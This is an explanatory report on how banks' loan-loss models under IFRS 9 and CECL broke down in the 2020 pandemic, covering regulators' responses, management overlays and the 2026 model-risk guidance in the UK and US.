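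Many more firms now have such systems to monitor. In their third survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. The figure rose to 86% in their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), according to *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026).

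Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that more than half of firms' most important systems involve third-party AI. In the 2024 survey, a third of all AI uses came from third parties, but the two figures can't show a trend because Wraight's covers only the most important systems.

Smaller banks had told the Bank in 2020 that the pandemic was increasing their use of outside data and models. Bholat and colleagues warned that a bank may find a supplier's model harder to understand and monitor, and that banks using the same one could all make the same mistake. Adoption figures suggest that another sudden change in behaviour would affect more firms, many of which would need a supplier to spot the problem, though the figures don't show how well the models work.

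### Why loan-loss models gave implausible results

Banks in the United Kingdom and the European Union follow an international accounting standard called IFRS 9, which requires them to set money aside for expected credit losses before borrowers miss payments. A simple version of the calculation is:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost in a default × amount owed

A new loan normally starts in Stage 1, where the bank counts only the expected losses from defaults that could happen in the next 12 months. The loan moves to Stage 2 if its risk of default has increased significantly since the bank made it, and the bank then counts expected losses over the loan's remaining life. Stage 3 is for impaired loans.

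Moving loans between stages can sharply change how much a bank sets aside for losses. In an invented example, a bank has £100 million of loans with a 1% chance of default in the next year and a 4% chance over their lifetime, and it loses half of the debt when a borrower defaults. It sets aside £500,000 if the loans are in Stage 1 and £2 million if they are in Stage 2, even if every borrower has paid on time.

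The probability of default depends partly on economic forecasts. Andrea Enria, chair of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, told the largest euro-area banks in a letter, *Identification and measurement of credit risk* (2020), that a 3% fall in GDP tripled the probability of default on average in their own models. The letter also told banks to consider a threefold increase in the annualized lifetime probability as a backstop for moving a loan to Stage 2. A 3% fall in GDP could therefore be enough to move an average loan, if the bank expected the damage to last. If another 3% fall tripled the probability again, a loan that started with a 1% chance of default would have a 9% chance.

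The models were trained on data from recessions in which people who lost their jobs lost most of their income and then missed payments. In 2020 governments replaced much of that income, and lenders let borrowers pause their payments, so unemployment could rise steeply without the usual increase in defaults. This change in the relationship between unemployment and default was an example of concept drift. Adding government support as another input would not have helped much, because the training data contained no earlier program on that scale.

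Suppose a bank has £1 billion of loans, 1% of which default in a normal year, and each extra percentage point of unemployment has historically added 0.3 points to the default rate. Unemployment then rises by ten points, so a model based on that history predicts that 4% will default. But income support prevents two-thirds of the extra defaults, and payment holidays prevent half of the rest during the year, so the actual rate is 1.5%. If the bank loses half of each defaulted loan, the model predicts losses of £20 million and the bank loses £7.5 million.

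A model based on payment records, which did not show the skipped payments, could instead underestimate losses, still predicting a 1% default rate and losses of £5 million. The bank would then have loss estimates of £5 million and £20 million for the same loans, and good reason to doubt both.

### What regulators told banks in spring 2020

Regulators responded within weeks of the first lockdowns, partly because banks were about to close their accounts for the first quarter.

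| Body | Date in 2020 | Main message |
|---|---|---|
| PRA | 26 March | A payment holiday is not automatic evidence that a loan has become riskier |
| International Accounting Standards Board | 27 March | Banks should not apply their existing methods mechanically |
| US Congress | 27 March | Banks may delay new loss accounting and need not classify some modified loans as troubled |
| European Central Bank | 1 April | Banks should avoid assumptions that exaggerate the downturn's effect on lending |

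Sam Woods, the head of the PRA, gave the fullest reasons in a letter to chief executives, *Covid-19: IFRS 9, capital requirements and loan covenants* (2020). Lenders had generally treated a payment holiday granted to someone in financial difficulty as a reliable sign of increased risk, which made sense when they investigated each borrower's finances first. Under the government's scheme, almost anyone who expected difficulty could ask for a holiday, and lenders did not have to investigate. A request might mean the borrower was temporarily short of cash, but it was little help in predicting who would eventually default.

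Woods also warned that the usual relationships between economic conditions and credit risk might not be reliable. He asked banks to weigh the downturn against the support measures, and to assume in many cases that the economy would return to its long-term trend faster than they would normally forecast. He was particularly worried that banks would overestimate their losses and cut lending unnecessarily. The PRA published further guidance in early June, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *UK Prudential Regulator Publishes Further Guidance on IFRS 9 and Capital Requirements* (2020).

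The International Accounting Standards Board, which writes IFRS 9, similarly said in *IFRS 9 and covid-19* (2020) that a bank should consider adjusting its models' results by hand if the models could not reflect the pandemic. The accompanying announcement, the IFRS Foundation's *Application of IFRS 9 in the light of the coronavirus uncertainty* (2020), described the document as educational and stated that it did not change or add to the standard's requirements.

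In *IFRS 9 in the context of the coronavirus (COVID-19) pandemic* (Enria, 2020), the European Central Bank told banks to start their forecasts from its March projections. These included information only up to the end of February and so took no account of the lockdowns. Banks were to update the projections using their own judgement, and the central bank would not object if they assumed a recovery within 2020. Beyond the three years that the projections covered, banks should use long-term averages.

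This advice made banks' results less dependent on extreme short-term forecasts, but it also gave banks considerable freedom to choose mild ones. Regulators had an interest in the outcome too, because they wanted banks to keep lending. Under rules that predated the pandemic, UK banks could add back up to 70% of certain new provisions to their core capital during 2020. A bank that set aside an extra £100 million might therefore lose only £30 million of the capital that limits its lending.

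### The American exemptions

Congress let banks postpone or suspend some accounting requirements. Large US public companies were just starting to use the Current Expected Credit Losses (CECL) standard, which requires banks to estimate losses over a loan's whole life from the day they make it. The CARES Act allowed banks to delay CECL until the national emergency ended or until 31 December 2020, whichever came first. Congress later extended the final date to 1 January 2022, as the Congressional Research Service's *The CARES Act (P.L. 116-136)* (2021) explains.

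Community Banking Connections' *CECL and the CARES Act* reports that, in the view of the chief accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission, a bank that delayed CECL would still comply with US accounting principles. Banks that went ahead with CECL could instead delay its effect on their regulatory capital. A bank that used the statutory delay could switch to whatever remained of the capital relief once the delay expired, according to a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2020), which supervises national banks.

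A second exemption covered troubled debt restructurings, in which a lender gives a struggling borrower a concession it would not normally offer. Banks ordinarily had to record the potential loss. Under the law, now in the U.S. Code as *Temporary relief from troubled debt restructurings*, they could suspend this requirement for pandemic-related changes to loans that had been no more than 30 days late at the end of 2019. Like the separate CARES Act rule on credit bureau reporting, this exemption had the side effect of removing a sign of borrowers' distress, in this case from the banks' own accounts.

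The law also told regulators to defer to a bank's decision to use the exemption. On 7 April, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue revised interagency statement on loan modifications by financial institutions* (2020) added that examiners would not automatically downgrade loans affected by the pandemic or criticize prudent changes to them. Banks were supposed to record how many loans they modified, so regulators could still collect the figures.

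American banks that chose to delay CECL avoided implausible estimates under it, but they also did not have to produce a lifetime estimate that anyone could later compare with actual losses. European and British banks had to publish a figure even when they distrusted their models, so their manual adjustments mattered more.

### Management overlays

A management overlay, also called a post-model adjustment, is a manual adjustment that a bank makes to a model's output when it thinks the model misses something. Woods expected overlays to account for most of any substantial change in banks' loss estimates at the end of March 2020, because neither economic forecasts nor the models yet reflected recent events.

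An overlay can raise or lower a model's estimate. The bank in the earlier example might start with the £20 million that its unemployment-based model predicts and subtract £10 million for government support. Or it might start with the £5 million from its payment-based model and add £5 million for borrowers who will not resume paying after their payment holidays. Either way, it sets aside £10 million. The size or direction of an overlay is therefore a poor measure of how badly a model failed without knowing what kind of model it was.

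If the bank then loses only £7.5 million, it has £2.5 million left over. Releasing this money raises its profit in a later year, although that year's business has not improved. The bank might instead keep the money because it has a new reason to worry. Woods warned banks against counting the same risk twice, in a pandemic overlay and in one they already held for Britain's departure from the European Union. Overlays were evidently in use before 2020 and could build up.

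Banks arguably had no better option than overlays. They could not retrain a model on pandemic defaults that had not happened yet, and if they had waited for the data, they would have published figures they had good reason to think were wrong. They could make an overlay in days and reverse it when conditions changed. American delinquency rates fell while relief lasted, which supports the regulators' doubts about forecasts based on unemployment, at least in the short run.

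By December 2020, however, the European Central Bank had found evidence that some banks were misusing their discretion. Enria described several practices:

- Some banks took a "wait and see" approach when payment records no longer gave a warning. They assessed borrowers but did not reclassify any loans.
- Some raised the probability of default at which a loan moved to Stage 2, so fewer loans moved.
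- Some used economic forecasts in a biased way.

Enria also told banks not to decide in advance how many loans should be in Stage 2 and then adjust their thresholds to reach that number.

The letter doesn't say how many banks did any of this. It also describes better methods used by some banks, which had identified the industries in most trouble or developed new indicators. For households, the European Central Bank suggested replacing the missing payment records with data on borrowers' current-account transactions and the industries they worked in.

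The European Central Bank's emphasis had changed since April, when it encouraged banks to fall back on long-term averages. It now told them not to rely on those averages alone when reliable forecasts were available. Enria presented the two letters as consistent, and in a sense they were, because forecasts had become more reliable in the meantime. But a bank that had followed the most lenient parts of the first letter could have been criticized in the second.

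Overlays now had to match the direction of verifiable evidence, such as economic forecasts, and banks had to document and strictly oversee them. Where managers overrode an established method altogether, the change should affect only a small part of the bank's loans for a limited time. These conditions make abuse harder, but the test of direction is weak. In 2020, falling GDP pointed to higher losses while government support pointed to lower ones, so a bank could find evidence for an adjustment either way. The test also does little to establish whether the right amount was £5 million or £15 million.

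The need for overlays in spring 2020 is hard to dispute, but that doesn't mean each bank chose a sensible amount, and later losses don't fully show whether it did. A bank that set aside too much may have been careless, or it may have made a reasonable estimate before the government extended its support. An overlay is easier to check if the bank writes down a specific prediction, for example that one in five borrowers on payment holidays will fail to resume paying. An auditor could compare that figure with what happened within months of the holidays ending, but couldn't test an overlay for "economic uncertainty" in the same way.

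### The rules in 2026

UK regulators have not written separate rules for models that use AI. RegAlert's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (2026) reports that the Bank of England and the PRA told ministers in April 2026 that their approach builds on existing model risk principles, which apply whatever technology a bank uses. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that the PRA had also discussed with banks' chief risk officers how to apply the principles, including how to monitor models after launch. At related meetings in late 2025, banks and insurers broadly supported the existing approach and saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules.

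The House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) and said the Bank was acting proactively.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011, on 17 April 2026. The new text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Guynn, 2026), is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers several of the problems that banks met in 2020:

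- Banks should monitor whether a model still works as customers, products and markets change, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes.
- A model that no longer performs as expected may need an overlay, an adjustment or a complete rebuild.
- If a bank urgently needs a model before it has finished testing it, it should consider limiting its use or watching it more closely.
- Banks should consider whether a shared assumption or source of data could cause several models to fail at once.
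- They should also monitor models they buy from outside suppliers, even if the supplier won't reveal the code or data.

This guidance covers traditional credit scores and machine-learning fraud models, but not fixed rules that block certain payments, because the agencies exclude rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. Two parts of a bank's fraud system could therefore fall under different standards.

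The guidance is also not binding. The agencies will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or legal violations that result from poor model management. The guidance allows overlays as a normal response to a failing model but sets no enforceable limit on their size or duration. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) records that the agency withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models on the same day.

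The agencies left generative AI (systems that produce new content) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) out of the guidance because they considered the technology too new and fast-changing. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that bankers would have to resolve many of the difficulties with these systems on their own. The OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use these systems.
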